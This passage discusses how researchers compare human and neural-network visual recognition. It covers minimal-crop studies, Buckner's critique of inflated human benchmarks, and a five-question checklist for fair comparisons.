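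Other networks show sharp drops too. Srivastava, Ben-Yosef and Boix (2019), in *Minimal Images in Deep Neural Networks*, tested three standard networks on square regions at every position in 500 photographs. They looked for regions where shifting by one pixel, or shrinking the width by two, made a right answer wrong or a wrong answer right. For regions a fifth as wide as the photograph's shorter side, at least one way of shrinking the region changed whether ResNet was right in almost 8% of cases, and every way did in about 0.4%. People recognised the regions at similar rates before and after these changes. Fonaryov and Lindenbaum (2020), in *On the Minimal Recognizable Image Patch*, also found sharp drops when a specialised network chose the minimal crops.

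Together, these studies are good evidence that sudden failure on a slightly smaller crop is not unique to people. They do not show that networks recognise objects from the same parts as people do, and the minimal crops differed between the two. Ullman and colleagues found a real difference in which crops people and networks could recognise, but their stronger conclusion about what is critical for recognition doesn't follow. Funke and colleagues point out that the same reasoning would imply that people lack critical processes because they do badly on crops chosen by machines.

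Some recent comparisons still use only crops chosen by people. Rahmaniboldaji, Rybansky and colleagues (2026), in *Human–AI Divergence in Ego-Centric Action Recognition under Spatial and Spatiotemporal Manipulations*, cut 36 first-person kitchen videos into smaller and smaller crops and asked people to name the action. As the crops shrank, people's recognition fell by an average of 31 to 43 percentage points, depending on the action. For a video model, the average change ranged from a fall of 19 points to a rise of 2, where a rise means that the model became more confident with less of the picture.

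Rahmaniboldaji and colleagues tried to make the comparison fairer by matching the model to people on the minimal crops. For the action "put", people were right 59% of the time, so the researchers used the 59% of minimal crops on which the model was most confident. But the model's confidence on some of these crops was as low as 0.15, which left little room for it to fall further. The small gaps are therefore weak evidence for their conclusion that the model's performance declines more gradually than people's. Searching for the model's own minimal crops would be a better test.

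### When people are the right standard

The philosopher Cameron Buckner uses the word "anthropofabulation" for judging machines by an inflated idea of human ability. In *The Comparative Psychology of Artificial Intelligence*, he argues that researchers examine a machine's performance much more sceptically than the human performance they compare it with. In *Black Boxes or Unflattering Mirrors*, he finds a similar bias in four common criticisms of deep networks: that they need too much data, are brittle, cannot be understood, and exploit flaws in a task instead of learning to solve it.

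People's abilities look less ideal when researchers examine them the way they examine networks. For example, human recognition can also be brittle. Srivastava and colleagues cite earlier work in which small, deliberate changes to images impaired people's recognition when the images appeared very briefly.

Buckner's argument is a good reason to measure people's performance instead of assuming it, but it doesn't answer every criticism. Srivastava and colleagues compared their networks with people and found that the networks were far more sensitive to changes of one or two pixels.

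Comparisons with people can also lead researchers to overestimate machines. The essay *On Evaluating Cognitive Capabilities in Machines (and Other "Alien" Intelligences)* warns that tests designed for people may rest on assumptions that don't hold for AI systems, which may be able to memorise answers or exploit shortcuts. Someone who correctly sorts a few dozen drawings into open and closed shapes has almost certainly looked at the outlines. The same score is much weaker evidence that a network has done so, because the network may have learned from thousands of similar drawings. In *Bringing Comparative Cognition To Computers*, Voudouris, Cheke and Schulz (2025) argue that researchers must avoid both overstating and understating the similarities between machines and people.

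People are the right standard for some claims, even if comparing a network with them puts it at a disadvantage. If researchers propose a network as a model of human vision, it should succeed and fail on the same crops as people. A network whose performance drops sharply on different crops would still fail this test. The comparison by Ullman and colleagues remains useful for testing such claims.

Safe use can also require judging a model by a human standard. Someone who relies on a camera system will expect it to keep recognising an object when the picture shifts by one pixel, because people would. Srivastava and colleagues found that such small changes could alter both the label and the location that YOLO, a widely used object detector, gave an object. Learning that the network had a hidden competence, or that people fail on other images, would not help the user. The required accuracy should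 depend on the system's purpose, though, and for some purposes typical human accuracy may be too low.

### Five questions to ask of a comparison

Funke and colleagues offer a five-point checklist for comparing people and machines. The list below rephrases the points as practical questions, each with an error it could catch.

| Question | Error it could catch | Example |
|---|---|---|
| Do the systems differ only in the property under study? | Crediting one property with an effect that another may have caused | Changing a network's depth and pretraining together, then crediting depth |
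| Did both systems face equivalent conditions, including how the images were chosen? | Mistaking a difference in procedure for a difference in vision | Measuring a network's recognition gap only on crops chosen by people |
| Could another mechanism produce the same result? | Treating a sufficient mechanism as necessary, or as the one in use | Concluding that same-different problems require feedback |
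| On which other images and tasks does the mechanism matter? | Extending a result beyond the conditions tested | Assuming that training on repainted photographs protects against every kind of altered image |
| Would the explanation seem as likely if people solved the task differently? | Reading a human strategy into a network's score | Concluding from 99.95% accuracy that a network follows outlines |

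Training on repainted photographs helped networks cope with several kinds of distortion and common image damage, but Funke and colleagues think it is unlikely to help against tiny changes designed to fool a network.

The last question is the hardest to answer, because people can't decide to notice a regularity they don't see. A researcher could give a colleague a table of measurements from the drawings, with the two classes marked only A and B, and ask for a rule that separates them. Without outlines to look at, the colleague would have no reason to favour closure. This resembles Pfungst's tests in which nobody present knew the answer, except that here the colleague doesn't know what the task is supposed to be about.

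Researchers can also check their intuitions by writing down, before testing a network, which altered image sets they expect it to fail on and why. If they correctly predict the overall accuracy but not which images the network gets wrong, they probably don't yet know which rule it is using.
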